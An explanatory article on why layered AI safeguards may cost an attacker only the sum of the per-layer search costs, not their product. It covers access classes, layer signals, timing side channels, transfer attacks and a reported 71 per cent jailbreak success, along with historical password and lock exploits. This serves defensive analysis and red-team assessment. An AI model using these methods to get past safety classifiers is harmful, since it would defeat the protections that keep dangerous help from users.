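# Additive and multiplicative attacker cost in layered safeguards

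## Why several safeguards can cost an attacker a product or only a sum

A lock with three dials and ten positions on each dial has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. A thief who can learn only whether the lock opens may have to try all 1,000. Suppose instead that a fault makes each dial click at its correct position, whatever the other two dials show. The thief can turn the first dial until it clicks, leave it there, and go on to the next, which takes at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 trials. The faulty lock still has 1,000 combinations, and a random setting still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it, but the search is much shorter. A fourth dial would add up to 9,000 trials to the search if the dials are silent, but at most ten if they click.

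The same difference matters for the safeguards around AI systems. Companies that offer large language models (programs that write text in reply to a request) often use several safeguards in a row, so that a request for help with, say, a biological weapon has to get past all of them before the user receives an answer. Engineers call this defence in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, in which every slice has holes but a stack of slices lets nothing through as long as the holes do not line up. People who argue for such a stack often multiply the chances of getting past each safeguard. Used as a measure of the attacker's work, the result is correct for the silent lock but overstates the work about 33 times for the clicking lock. An attacker who can work on each safeguard separately, and keep what is already solved, faces roughly the sum of the work needed for each one.

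### The parts of a pipeline

Layered safeguards usually have three components, according to *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a summary of work by the research organisation FAR.AI with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). An *input classifier*, a separate model, checks the request before the main model answers. The main model is itself trained to refuse harmful requests. An *output classifier* then checks the answer before the user sees it. Each safeguard that can block a request or a response is a *layer*, and the *pipeline* is the whole system the user interacts with, made up of the model and all its layers. Other kinds of layer include classifiers that read the request and the response together and probes that read the main model's internal activity.

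*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind that summary, defines the two classifiers mathematically. Each produces a score between 0 and 1 and has a threshold. If the request scores below the input threshold and the response scores below the output threshold, the pipeline returns the model's response unchanged. Otherwise it refuses, for example by returning empty text. Lower thresholds stop more attacks but also more harmless requests, which limits how strict any one layer can be. In their tests, McKenzie and colleagues let every pipeline refuse 15 per cent of harmless requests, a rate they consider too high for most real products.

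Many providers also need account monitoring, which, unlike the other layers, looks across many requests and can detect someone who keeps trying. *CivicShield* (Patil, 2026), a proposed design for government chatbots, includes a component that compares the frequency, length and topics of a user's messages with those of normal conversations and ends the session when it detects an attack with high confidence. Patil also proposes a circuit breaker that restricts or ends a session after a set number of violations. Such a rule has little effect on the odds that a single request succeeds, but it sets a *query budget*, which is the number of attempts, or of blocked attempts, that the provider allows before cutting off access.

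An *attempt* is one request sent to the pipeline in search of a bypass, and the *bypass probability* of a layer is the chance that one newly chosen attempt passes it. An attacker must pass every layer to succeed, but can still fail after doing so if the question is so heavily disguised that the model answers a different one. McKenzie and colleagues therefore grade each answer against the original harmful question, not the attacker's wording of it, and count only answers that receive the highest grade for harmfulness.

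### The product argument and the two claims inside it

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) works through an example of the usual arithmetic, in which a user writes an instruction meant to override the system's rules. The model refuses 60 per cent of such requests, the input classifier stops 70 per cent and the output filter stops 50 per cent. Multiplying the shares that get past each layer gives 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, so 6 per cent get through all three, compared with 40 per cent with the model alone. Patil applies the same method to four layers and a slow, multi-message attack, and gets 0.30 × 0.15 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.00045, or 0.045 per cent. Neither calculation uses rates measured on a pipeline. Darapaneni and colleagues call their figures illustrative, and Patil's are estimates based on the literature.

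The argument is appealing because even mediocre layers seem to combine into a strong defence. It also seems to follow that an attacker would need about 17 attempts on average if 6 per cent of attempts succeed, and about 2,200 if 0.045 per cent succeed. This reasoning conflates two claims. The first is that the chance of a single attempt passing every layer is the product of the bypass probabilities. The second is that the number of attempts an attacker needs in a search is the product of the numbers needed to get past each layer alone.

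The claim about a single attempt holds when the layers fail independently. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) give the chance that two layers judging the same input both fail as the product of their bypass probabilities plus a correction that grows with the correlation between their failures. The correction is zero when the failures are uncorrelated. Darapaneni and colleagues describe some sources of correlation. A judge built from the same family of models as the main model tends to fail on the same inputs, and two classifiers that cannot parse Telugu in Latin script will both miss a request written that way. They also note that a layer contributes nothing against an attack that never reaches it. In their example, a hostile instruction hidden in a retrieved document gets past the model alone 80 per cent of the time, and adding an input classifier, which does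 not read retrieved documents, lowers this only to 76 per cent.

Some pairs of layers fail more independently than others. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) studied layers that approve or block the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4 per cent of the actions it should have blocked, and a language model acting as judge missed 10.5 per cent. If these misses were independent, the two layers together would miss 1.4 per cent, and they actually missed 1.3 per cent. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5 per cent would together miss 1.1 per cent if their misses were independent, but they missed 5.2 per cent. Multiplying miss rates can therefore give a nearly exact estimate for layers that work in very different ways, but one that is far too low for layers that resemble each other.

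Nobody was attacking Yang's layers, however. The test actions were a fixed collection, written in advance, and Yang warns that a near-independent result on such a collection gives no protection against an attacker who goes looking for the actions that both layers miss. This is where the claim about the search comes apart from the claim about the single attempt. Grant Patil's four bypass probabilities and grant perfect independence. An attacker who starts afresh each time and learns nothing from a failure needs about 2,200 attempts on average. An attacker who can solve the four layers in turn, keeping each solution while working on the next, needs about 3 + 7 + 5 + 20 = 35. The layers are equally strong in both cases and equally independent. With the textbook's weaker layers the gap is smaller, about 17 attempts against 8, so the product misleads most about the pipelines that look strongest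 on paper. (All these counts are idealised: they assume that every new attempt has the same chance as the last, whereas some requests may fail however often the attacker rewords them.)

The attacker who needs 2,200 attempts is running a *joint search*, learning something only when an attempt passes every layer at once. The attacker who needs 35 is running a *separate search*, which solves one layer at a time and keeps each solution. McKenzie and colleagues used a separate search against an AI pipeline and got harmful answers to 71 per cent of a set of dangerous questions. A conventional attack on the same pipeline had got none.

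A search splits in this way only if the attacker can tell when a layer is solved and the solution still works when later layers are added. The clicks on the faulty lock would be of little use if turning the second dial knocked the first out of place. *Retention* is the probability that a part solved for earlier layers still works once the attacker adds the next layer's part. With AI systems it is often below one, because all the parts share a single text that the model has to read and answer. McKenzie and colleagues saw some of this interference when their combined attack worked less well on the bare model than the conventional attack did. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out more generally that an attacker may be able to defeat each of two layers with an input made for that layer, yet have no single input that defeats both. Results for each layer under its own attack, whether good or bad, do not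 establish how the whole pipeline will perform. The plain sum is thus a low estimate of the attacker's cost, and poor retention can raise the cost well above it.

### Three classes of access

The kind of search an attacker can do depends largely on what they can run and what they get back. In McKenzie and colleagues' terminology, there are three classes of access.

With *separable access*, the attacker can run each layer alone and see its verdict. Full separable access is an odd case, as the paper points out, since anyone who can run the bare model has no need to get past its classifiers. It matters because partial or indirect versions are common. Some companies offer a classifier as a standalone service, and the paper gives OpenAI's Moderation API as an example. An attacker can also build a substitute pipeline from openly published models, defeat it layer by layer, and then use the result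 on the real system. This method, called *transfer*, needs hardly any contact with the real pipeline until the end.

With *semi-separable access*, the attacker can send requests only to the whole pipeline but can tell which layer blocked them. Anything about a response that reveals this is a *layer signal*. The signal may be in the message, as when a classifier's block always produces the same sentence while the model's own refusals vary in wording. A layer signal that is not part of the message is a *side channel*. The standard example is response time, since a pipeline that stops at the input classifier can reply sooner than one that writes an answer and then withholds it. When McKenzie and colleagues tested commercial systems in 2025, the programming interface of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 disclosed which component had blocked a request, and they could infer the same for OpenAI's GPT-5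 from side channels over successive requests. An attacker with semi-separable access can still split the search by layer, but has less freedom than one with separable access. A block at the input classifier hides what the later layers would have done, so the attacker must get past the classifiers in order and can test the output classifier only on text the model can be made to write.

With *inseparable access*, the attacker learns only that the pipeline as a whole blocked the request. This is the silent lock, the condition under which multiplying the layers' costs is most defensible. It may also be rare, and McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) call it "probably unrealistic" in the conference version of *STACK*. The 2025 version explains that side-channel attacks on real systems are frequent, including timing attacks on RSA, a widely used encryption method. Attackers with inseparable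 access to the real pipeline also often have separable access to a substitute, and transfer attacks exploit this combination.

McKenzie and colleagues also record how much the attacker sees of each layer, from only its accept or reject decision (black-box access) to its internal scores and workings (white-box access). More detail makes an individual layer quicker to solve. But whether the attacker's effort multiplies or adds across layers depends on whether the attacker can solve the layers one at a time, which the level of detail does not determine by itself.

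A designer or assessor therefore has two costs to calculate, one for a joint search and one for a separate search, using bypass probabilities and retention measured on the actual pipeline. The lower figure is safer to plan with until there is evidence that outsiders cannot split the search. To get that evidence, they need to check, with only an ordinary user's access, whether refusals differ by layer in wording, format or delay, and whether any layer, or a close relative of one, is publicly available elsewhere. If the check finds a way to split the search, the designer can return the same refusal whichever layer fires, keep secret which models serve as layers, build the layers so that a solution to one is useless without the others, or tighten the query budget. Most of these changes do not affect the bypass probabilities, so an assessment that reports only the product of those probabilities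 will give the pipeline the same rating before and after the repair.

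## Calculating the expected cost of a search

The costs of joint and separate searches both follow from one result about repeated trials. The derivations and worked figures here are original unless a sentence names their source.

Take one layer with bypass probability p, and suppose that every attempt has this same chance of passing, whatever happened before. Let E be the average number of attempts up to and including the first that passes. The attacker always spends one attempt. With probability p it passes and the search ends there. With probability 1 − p it fails, and because a failure leaves the later chances as they were, the attacker is back at the start with an average of E attempts still to come. Therefore

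E = 1 + (1 − p) × E

Subtracting (1 − p) × E from both sides leaves p × E = 1, so E = 1/p, which is the mean of a geometric distribution. If a layer lets through one attempt in 100, an attacker needs 100 attempts on average to get past it.

The number of attempts an attacker needs varies widely around the mean. The probability of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one pass within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1/100, one attacker in ten gets through within about 11 attempts, half get through within 69, and one in ten is still trying after 229. Although the average is 100 attempts, about 40 per cent of attackers succeed within the first 50.

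### From one layer to several

In a joint search the whole pipeline behaves like one layer with one bypass probability. If the k layers fail independently, that probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, and the expected cost is one divided by it:

joint search: 1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ)

In a separate search, layer i takes 1/pᵢ attempts on average, and the average of the total is the total of the averages:

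separate search: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/pₖ

If three layers each let through 1 attempt in 100, an attacker who must get past all three in the same attempt needs 1,000,000 attempts on average, while an attacker who can work on each layer separately needs 300. A fourth layer of the same strength multiplies the first number by 100 but adds only 100 to the second.

| Layers, each with p = 1/100 | Joint search, average attempts | Separate search, average attempts | Joint search, success within 1,000 attempts | Separate search, success within 1,000 attempts |
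|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 200 | 9.5% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 400 | 0.001% | 99.0% |

The percentages for the joint search come from the formula for repeated attempts, which for three layers gives 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1 per cent. In the separate search, each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of passing the attacker's current layer, so the attacker needs at least three passes in 1,000 attempts. The chances of zero, one and two passes are 0.004, 0.044 and 0.220 per cent, which leaves 99.7 per cent for three or more.

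The meaning of "attempt" depends on the attacker's access. With separable access, each of the 300 attempts runs only one layer, possibly on the attacker's own computer, and the attacker then needs one more attempt to try the assembled parts on the real pipeline. With semi-separable access, the attacker sends all 300 attempts to the real pipeline, where the provider can count them.

Ashby (1952) compared the two formulas in *Design for a Brain* to ask how a nervous system with a vast number of parts could settle into a workable arrangement. He gave each of N variables a probability p of becoming stable in any one second. If all of them have to become stable in the same second, the average wait is (1/p)ᴺ seconds. If they become stable one after another and stay stable, it is N/p seconds. He illustrated the difference with a person watching passing cars for number plates that end in 0, 1, 2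 and so on up to 9. Seeing all ten endings in order on consecutive cars takes about 10,000,000,000 cars. If other cars may pass in between, the formula gives 100 cars, although Ashby's own figure is about fifty.

Ashby also considered variables that settle independently and at the same time, and estimated the wait at roughly 1/p. This corresponds to an attacker who sees every layer's verdict on every attempt and can change all the parts at once. With three layers at 1/100 each, the attack takes as long as the slowest of three simultaneous searches, about 183 attempts on average. The sum is therefore not a minimum, even when the parts do not interfere. A pipeline that stops at the first block prevents this kind of search because the attacker does not see the later layers' verdicts.

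### Why the strongest layer dominates the sum

When an attacker can search k layers separately, the total cost is the sum of the layers' costs. This sum is at least the cost of the strongest layer, since the other layers only add to it, and at most k times that cost, since no other layer's cost is higher. It equals k times that cost only if all the layers are equally strong.

The strongest of Patil's four layers would take 20 attempts to get past alone. The three weaker layers together add 15 attempts in a separate search, but multiply the original 20 by 111 in a joint search.

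The formulas also have different implications for which layer to improve. Halving any one of the four probabilities doubles the expected number of attempts in a joint search, so a designer who expects one has no reason to prefer one layer to another. In a separate search, halving the weakest layer's probability from 0.30 to 0.15 adds 3.3 attempts, while halving the strongest layer's from 0.05 to 0.025 adds 20. If both improvements cost the same, a designer who expects a separate search should improve the strongest layer. The usual advice to repair the weakest link is sound when an attacker can choose which link to break, but here the attacker has to break all of them.

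### Many attackers instead of many attempts

*Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019), a computer security study from the research institute RAND, gives the probability that at least one of N attackers gets past n defences. If each defence fails with probability p and all failures are independent, this probability is 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ. The same formula applies to a joint search in which one attacker makes N attempts, because the chance that at least one attempt succeeds does not depend on who makes them.

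Lohn concludes that as attackers multiply, the number of defences needed to hold the risk steady rises more and more slowly. If an attacker has a 1/100 chance of getting through each layer, a hundred times as many attackers require about one more layer. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) applies similar reasoning to large numbers of cyberattacks by AI systems, and concludes that fairly small increases in the number or quality of defences may hold off an exponential increase in independent attackers. The paper presents its models as simplifications.

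In an AI pipeline, whether one more layer offsets a hundredfold increase in attempts depends on the kind of search. It does if each attacker has to pass all the layers at once. If attackers can search for a way past each layer separately, the sum of the expected attempts for each layer has to rise a hundredfold. When each layer lets through one attempt in 100, that means replacing three layers with 300, or with three that each let through one attempt in 10,000.

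In Lohn's model, similar attackers are easier to stop because a defence that foils one tends to foil the rest, so he thinks the close communities that hackers form help the defender. In a separate search, however, members of a close community can share the parts they have solved. If one member makes 100 attempts to solve the input classifier, the others don't have to repeat that work, and the group in effect runs a single search with a pooled budget.

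Lohn calls the multiplicative strategy Blockade and also describes a second strategy, Delay, in which the attacker breaks the defences one by one and the defender relies on the time this takes. The times add, but the defender also looks for broken defences and repairs them, so the number broken at any moment levels off. In his model, the defender is safe if the number of defences exceeds the time needed to discover the attacker divided by the time needed to break one defence. If discovery takes ten days and each defence holds for one, eleven defences are enough, though none of them is strong. An additive cost can therefore protect a system if someone is watching and can act, but without detection or repair, the attacker gets in after the total time needed to break every defence.

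### Searches that split only in part

A real pipeline may reveal which layer blocked some attempts but not others. Suppose outsiders can recognise a block by the input classifier but cannot tell the model's own refusal from a block by the output classifier. The attacker can get past the input classifier alone in 100 attempts, but must then get past the other two layers jointly, which takes 100 × 100 = 10,000. The expected total is 10,100 attempts. In general, one multiplies the attempts needed for each layer within a group that outsiders cannot tell apart, then adds the results for all the groups.

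The expected attempts for each group are added together, so the largest group largely determines the total. Four layers, each with a 1/100 chance of being passed, take an expected 20,000 attempts if they form two indistinguishable pairs. They take 1,000,100 if three are indistinguishable and one stands out, and 100,000,000 if all four are indistinguishable. A designer who can disguise only some of the layers does better to put those in a single group than in several small ones.

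Interference between the parts also raises the cost, by lowering the retention, r. An attempt at layer 2 now has to do two things: get the new part past layer 2, with probability p₂, and leave the old part working, with probability r. If these are independent, the attempt succeeds with probability p₂ × r, and the expected cost becomes

1/p₁ + 1/(p₂ × r) + … + 1/(pₖ × r)

The first term has no r because the attacker has not yet solved any layer. With three layers at 1/100, perfect retention gives an expected total of 300 attempts. Retention of 0.5 gives 100 + 200 + 200 = 500, and retention of 0.1 gives 100 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,100. Even if nine additions in ten ruin the earlier work, the joint search still takes nearly 500 times as many attempts as the separate one.

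The advantage of searching one layer at a time disappears only when retention falls to the level of chance, where an earlier solution is no more likely to work than a fresh attempt. The first stage still takes an average of 100 attempts. While the attacker works on layer 2, layer 1 opens only one time in 100, so the second stage takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 attempts. While the attacker works on layer 3, layers 1 and 2 open together only one time in 10,000, so the last stage takes 1,000,000. The total is 1,010,100 attempts, slightly more than the 1,000,000 for a joint search, because the work on the first two stages did not help with the third.

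Using a single r for every stage can understate the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each solved part survives an addition with probability s, independently of the others, all of them survive with probability s when there is one, s × s when there are two, and so on. With s = 0.1, the three layers take 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,100 attempts. Moderate interference therefore matters a great deal in long stacks. Ten layers at 1/100 take 1,000 attempts if every part survives, but 102,300 if each survives half the time, because each stage then takes twice as many attempts as the one before. This growth is exponential, as in a joint search, but far slower.

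An attacker with separable access may not discover until the end that the solutions to different layers interfere with each other. Suppose the attacker solves three layers separately in a total of 300 attempts, then uses one more attempt to test the combined solution, which works one time in ten. If every failure means starting again, the attacker needs an average of ten rounds of 301 attempts, or 3,010 in total. The actual number is probably lower, since an attacker who has kept several solutions for each layer can try other combinations before solving any layer again.

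The signal that shows which layer blocked an attempt can be noisy. Response times, for instance, vary with traffic, so a single slow reply may not identify the layer. If the attacker has to repeat each attempt m times to be sure, searching the layers separately takes m times as many attempts. For three layers, each passed with probability 1/100, the expected total is 300 × m attempts. This is fewer than the 1,000,000 expected for the joint search until m exceeds 1,000,000/300, or about 3,333.

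Averaging m measurements divides the random variation by the square root of m. Suppose the times for two kinds of block differ by d on average, and each measurement has a standard deviation of σ. For the difference to be twice the variation that remains after averaging, the attacker needs an m of about 4 × (σ/d)². Forcing the attacker to make 3,333 measurements therefore takes a σ about 29 times as large as d. A designer can reach that ratio by adding randomness or by shrinking the difference, and halving the difference quadruples m. This estimate overstates the attacker's work, because an attacker can repeat only the attempts that look promising.

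The threshold for m falls quickly with fewer or weaker layers. It is 50 for two layers at 1/100, about 63 for Patil's four layers, and about 2 for the textbook's three layers, where even the joint search takes few attempts. The effects of noise and interference also multiply. With r = 0.1 and m = 10, the three-layer example takes 21,000 attempts, still less than a fortieth of the number needed for the joint search.

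### Dependence and separability

The product is also misleading when layers are *dependent*, meaning that passing one layer makes passing the next more likely within the same attempt. This is different from *separability*, which concerns what the attacker can learn from one attempt and keep for the next. A pipeline can have either property without the other, and the calculation has to treat them differently.

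When layers are dependent, the joint formula still applies, but with different numbers. The chance of passing two layers is the chance of passing layer 1 multiplied by the chance of passing layer 2 among attempts that have passed layer 1. A third layer adds another factor, its pass rate among attempts that have passed the first two. Multiplying these conditional probabilities always gives the right answer for a single attempt, while multiplying the ordinary bypass probabilities does so only when they equal the conditional ones.

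Alotaibi and Ahmed write the correction for two layers in terms of the correlation ρ between their failures:

chance of passing both = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

For strong layers, even a weak correlation can make the correction larger than the product. Two independent layers that each fail on 1 in 100 attempts let through 1 attempt in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.1, they let through a fraction 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109, so the expected joint search falls by about nine-tenths, from 10,000 attempts to about 917. At a correlation of 1, the layers fail on exactly the same attempts, and the expected search is 100 attempts, the same as for one layer.

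If one layer is especially likely to catch attempts that pass the other, ρ is negative and the correction lowers the chance of passing both. For two layers that each let through 1/100 of attempts, a ρ of about −0.0101 brings that chance to zero. In practice, a correlation this close to zero is hard to distinguish from none, so a small estimated correlation is, by itself, weak evidence of how rare joint bypasses are.

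For more layers, Lohn uses a rougher method, a dependence factor f that multiplies the joint probability once for every layer after the first. With f = 10, three layers that each let through 1/100 of attempts together let through 10 × 10 × 1/1,000,000, or one in 10,000, so the joint search takes 10,000 attempts instead of a million. With f = 100, the layers are duplicates and the search takes 100 attempts.

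If an attacker can search each layer separately, the expected numbers of attempts add instead of multiplying, however independent the layers are. If a designer makes the layers more diverse, so that f falls from 10 to 1, a joint search goes from 10,000 attempts to 1,000,000, but a separate search goes only from perhaps 120 to 300. The figure of 120 assumes that the parts an attacker adds benefit from the same dependence, so that each later layer takes 10 attempts instead of 100. An assessor can measure the added diversity, but most of its value depends on keeping the search joint.

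Estimating dependence and estimating separability require different evidence. To estimate dependence, an assessor sends the same attempts through every layer, even after one layer has blocked them, and counts how many pass each combination of layers. To estimate separability, the assessor has to examine what an outsider receives, which a table of joint pass rates does not include.

Even the conditional probabilities need care in a deployed pipeline. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that their formula describes two layers checking the same input in parallel, whereas real layers run in sequence, and a layer that rewrites the request changes the input to the next. When they attacked an assembled stack of six layers directly, it failed on 57 per cent of harmful requests, compared with the 47 per cent estimated from results for the separate layers.

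### What the formulas assume

All the figures for a separate search assume that the attacker can change the part of an attempt that affects one layer without changing the part that affects another. Whether a given pipeline allows this needs testing. The formulas also assume that a part, once solved, keeps working. If the provider retrains the input classifier halfway through a search, the attacker may have to return to the first stage, much as when a defence is repaired in Lohn's model.

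The calculation also assumes that the attacker guesses at random and may repeat failed guesses. An attacker who never repeats one needs about half as many guesses on average. *How Unlikely?*, a note on a University of Arkansas website, gives the example of an eight-digit number, which has 100 million possibilities and takes about 50 million guesses on average without repeats. For three dials with 100 positions each, the average falls from 1,000,000 to about 500,000 in a joint search and from 300 to about 150 in a separate one, so the ratio between the two searches hardly changes.

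Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success can also mislead when some requests are easier than others. Suppose that half of all harmful requests have a bypass probability of 0.019 at some layer and the other half 0.001. An assessor who pools the results will measure 0.01 and expect 100 attempts. The easy requests take 53 attempts on average and the hard ones 1,000, so the mean over all requests is 526. The higher mean does not help against an attacker who is content with any of the requests, because that attacker will pick an easy one and need 53 attempts on average. The assessor should calculate the expected number of attempts for each request, or at least for those whose answers would do most harm.

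Most published success rates describe a whole search rather than a single attempt, so an assessor has to convert them before using them in these formulas. If a tester makes 200 attempts at each request and eventually succeeds with 10 per cent of the requests, the bypass probability per attempt is about 0.0005, and the expected cost is about 1,900 attempts. Using 10 per cent as p would give an expected cost of 10 attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed's figures come from searches of up to 30 rounds with 24 candidates each. One classifier let through 3 per cent of requests in those searches, but 19 per cent under a different attack method with a thirtieth of the search budget. A bypass probability therefore depends on both the layer and the attacker, and an assessor has to measure it again when a better attack appears.

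The cost of searching one layer at a time is easier to check directly than the cost of a joint search, because an ordinary test can check each layer separately. If n random attempts all fail, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the bypass probability is below about 3/n, because a larger probability would have produced at least one pass in at least 95 per cent of such tests. About 300 failures are therefore enough to show that a layer lets through less than one attempt in 100, but showing that a whole pipeline lets through less than one in a million takes about 3,000,000. Few testers will ever make that many attempts, so they nearly always have to extrapolate the cost of a joint search from the single layers.

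Finally, the calculation assumes that the attacker gets only a yes or no for each attempt. With more detailed feedback, even an attacker who cannot identify the layers may need fewer attempts than the product of the numbers needed for each layer alone. For example, a lock with three dials of 100 positions might display how many dials are correct, without showing which. A thief could turn one dial until the number goes up, leave it there, and turn the next. The search would take about as long as on a lock whose dials each click at the correct position. A pipeline that returned one combined risk score for each request could have the same weakness if the score changed whenever the attacker made progress against any layer.

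An attacker can also learn from refusals that come without a score. The formula for a joint search assumes that the thousandth attempt has the same chance of success as the first. That is true for a thief spinning dials at random, but a person or program can notice which wordings fail and stop using them. Suppose that an attacker starts with one chance in a million and learns enough from every 100 refusals to double it. Half of such searches would succeed within about 1,270 attempts, whereas an attacker who never improved would need a million attempts on average. The doubling rate is arbitrary, and real learning may be much slower or may stop altogether, but even a small steady gain compounds over a long search.

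## Locks, passwords and ciphers whose search was split into parts

Several designers of passwords, locks and ciphers expected attackers to need as many guesses as the product of the possibilities for each part of the secret. Attackers later searched the parts separately and needed only the sum. These cases are easier to check than an AI pipeline because the possibilities can be counted exactly. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities whoever attacks it, whereas the probability of bypassing a classifier depends on the attacker. In three of the six cases here, the attacker learned about one part of the secret from how the real system responded. In the other three, the way the designers had combined the parts let the attacker check each one without any response from the system.

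### Searches split by a response

On TENEX, a 1970s operating system, a user could open another person's directory by giving its password. Each character could take 128 values, so guessing a password of n characters should have taken 128ⁿ/2 tries on average. The system also waited three seconds after each wrong password. Lampson (1983) explains in *Hints for Computer System Design* why the average was actually about 64n tries.

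TENEX compared a guess with the password one character at a time and stopped at the first mismatch. It was not supposed to reveal how far it had got. But it notified a user's program whenever anything, including TENEX itself, tried to read a page of memory the program did not have. The program could also choose where in memory to place its guess, so an attacker could make the guess run past the end of the last available page. If a character before the edge was wrong, the program got the message for a bad password. If they were all correct, TENEX read on and triggered the memory notice. An attacker could therefore find each character in about 64 tries, whatever the others were.

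For an eight-character password, searching for each character separately cuts the average from about 36,000 trillion tries to 512. With the three-second delay, the joint search would have taken more than three billion years, but the separate search takes only about 25 minutes. A delay multiplies the time for either search by the same factor, so a delay that seems long enough to prevent a joint search may barely hinder a separate one.

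Lampson calls the features behind the flaw "innocent-looking", and none of them was a mistake by itself. He blames the complexity of the interface, which had more possible outcomes than the designers considered when they wrote the password check. His account suggests a simple repair, in which the system copies the whole guess into its own memory before comparing any of it. Any missing page then produces its notice before the comparison starts, so the notice no longer depends on the password.

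Wi-Fi Protected Setup, a much newer standard for connecting devices to a home wireless network, has a similar gap. A router that follows the standard has an eight-digit PIN, often printed on its label. The last digit is a checksum calculated from the other seven, so only 10,000,000 of the 100,000,000 possible combinations are valid. Viehböck (2011) found in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* that an attacker needed at most 11,000 attempts to guess the PIN.

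The connecting device proves that it knows the first four digits of the PIN, then the last four. The router sends an error message as soon as either proof fails, so an attacker can tell which half was wrong. Finding the first half takes at most 10,000 attempts, and finding the second takes at most 1,000 because its last digit is a checksum. On the routers Viehböck measured, each attempt took between half a second and three seconds. At 1.3 seconds per attempt, the whole search takes just under four hours, whereas trying all 10,000,000 possible PINs would take about five months.

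Delaying the error message until the end would not have fixed this, because the router's next message contains proof that it has the first half of the PIN, and the device can check that proof against its guess. If the router sent a meaningless proof after a wrong guess, the check would fail and the device would still learn that the guess was wrong. The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), a public warning from a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, listed no practical solution and advised owners to switch the feature off.

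Manufacturers could at least slow the search by making routers lock after repeated wrong PINs. Viehböck calculated that a one-hour lock after every five wrong attempts would lengthen the search to about 92 days, but he thought a determined attacker might still wait that long, since routers typically run for months. The same rule would have lengthened a search of all 10,000,000 PINs to about 230 years. The manufacturer Technicolor told the CERT Coordination Center that it would lock its routers after ten wrong PINs until the owner reset them.

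An attacker can split the search for a master key into parts even though each attempt reveals only whether the key works. In an ordinary pin-tumbler lock, the key has to lift each of several stacks of pins to the right height. With six stacks and ten possible heights for each, there are 1,000,000 different keys. In a building with a master key, locksmiths usually give each stack two correct heights, one for the tenant's key and one for the master, so that both keys open the lock.

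The stacks work independently, so the lock also opens for keys that mix the two sets of heights. With six stacks, 64 keys open it. Blaze (2002), in *Cryptology and Physical Security*, showed that anyone with one tenant's key can use this independence to find the master key. The tenant's key is already correct at every stack, so a copy that differs at only one stack tests that stack alone. The search takes at most 9 trials per stack, or 54 in all. With P stacks and D heights, there are Dᴾ possible keys, but the attacker needs at most P × (D − 1) trials. Blaze tried the method on institutional systems with locks from five manufacturers and found the master key every time, generally within a few minutes. In the cheapest version, the blank keys cost less than about two dollars.

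The manufacturers had no layer signal to hide, because the lock reveals only whether it turns, which is the least any lock can reveal. An insider who already has a working key can use that result to test a single pin stack.

Blaze describes two repairs. The first is a master-ring lock, which can turn along either of two separate surfaces, but only if all the stacks line up with the same one. A key that mixes the two sets of heights no longer opens it, so finding the right height for one stack doesn't help an attacker unless the heights for the rest are right too. But these locks need special hardware, and they are easier to attack than the ordinary design if the attacker can take one apart. The second, cheaper repair is to cut some stacks at extra heights that belong to neither key. With one false cut in each of six stacks, searching a single lock leaves 64 candidates for the master key.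 However, false cuts use up combinations that other locks in the building could have had, and an attacker with access to more locks can rule candidates out.

### Searches split by structure

LAN Manager, Microsoft's networking software of the 1980s, stored each password as a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from the password and hard to turn back into it. A thief who copied the hash could hash guesses on another computer and check whether any matched. The software allowed up to 14 characters and converted letters to capitals, which left 69 characters on an ordinary English keyboard. A full-length password therefore had 69¹⁴, or about 55 trillion trillion, possibilities.

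But the software split the password into two halves of seven characters, hashed each half separately and stored both results. Each half has 69⁷ possibilities, about 7.4 trillion. Because both halves are hashed the same way, the thief can compare every guess with both stored results at once, so about 7.4 trillion guesses are enough for the whole password. This is the simultaneous search that Ashby described, and it takes even fewer guesses than the sum of two separate searches.

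The split also undid the benefit of longer passwords. An eighth character should have made the search 69 times as long, but it was alone in the second half, where a thief could find it in at most 69 guesses. If the password had seven characters or fewer, the second half was empty. An empty half had the same hash for every user, so anyone who saw the stored value could tell that the password was short.

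The thief never needs to log in, so making all failed logins look the same would not have helped. The hash calculation itself had to change. Microsoft's later NT hash takes the whole password as one input, so an attacker cannot check a guess at half of it.

Double encryption raised the same problem in cryptography. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was a cipher the United States government adopted in the 1970s. According to *Data Encryption Standard*, a history from the American standards agency NIST, each key had 56 bits, and an attacker trying keys one by one would need to try half of them on average. Critics expected computers to make such a search possible before long. Encrypting a message twice with different keys seems to prevent this, because there are then 2¹¹² pairs of keys to try.

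An attacker who has one message in both its original and encrypted forms can avoid trying every pair of keys. Pommerening's lecture notes, *Bitblock Ciphers*, describe an attacker who makes one table by encrypting the original under every possible first key and another by decrypting the final text under every possible second key. The correct pair of keys produces the same halfway text in both tables. Making the tables takes 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ operations, so the second encryption only doubles the work of searching for a single key. Trying every pair would multiply that work by 2⁵⁶, or about 72,000 trillion.

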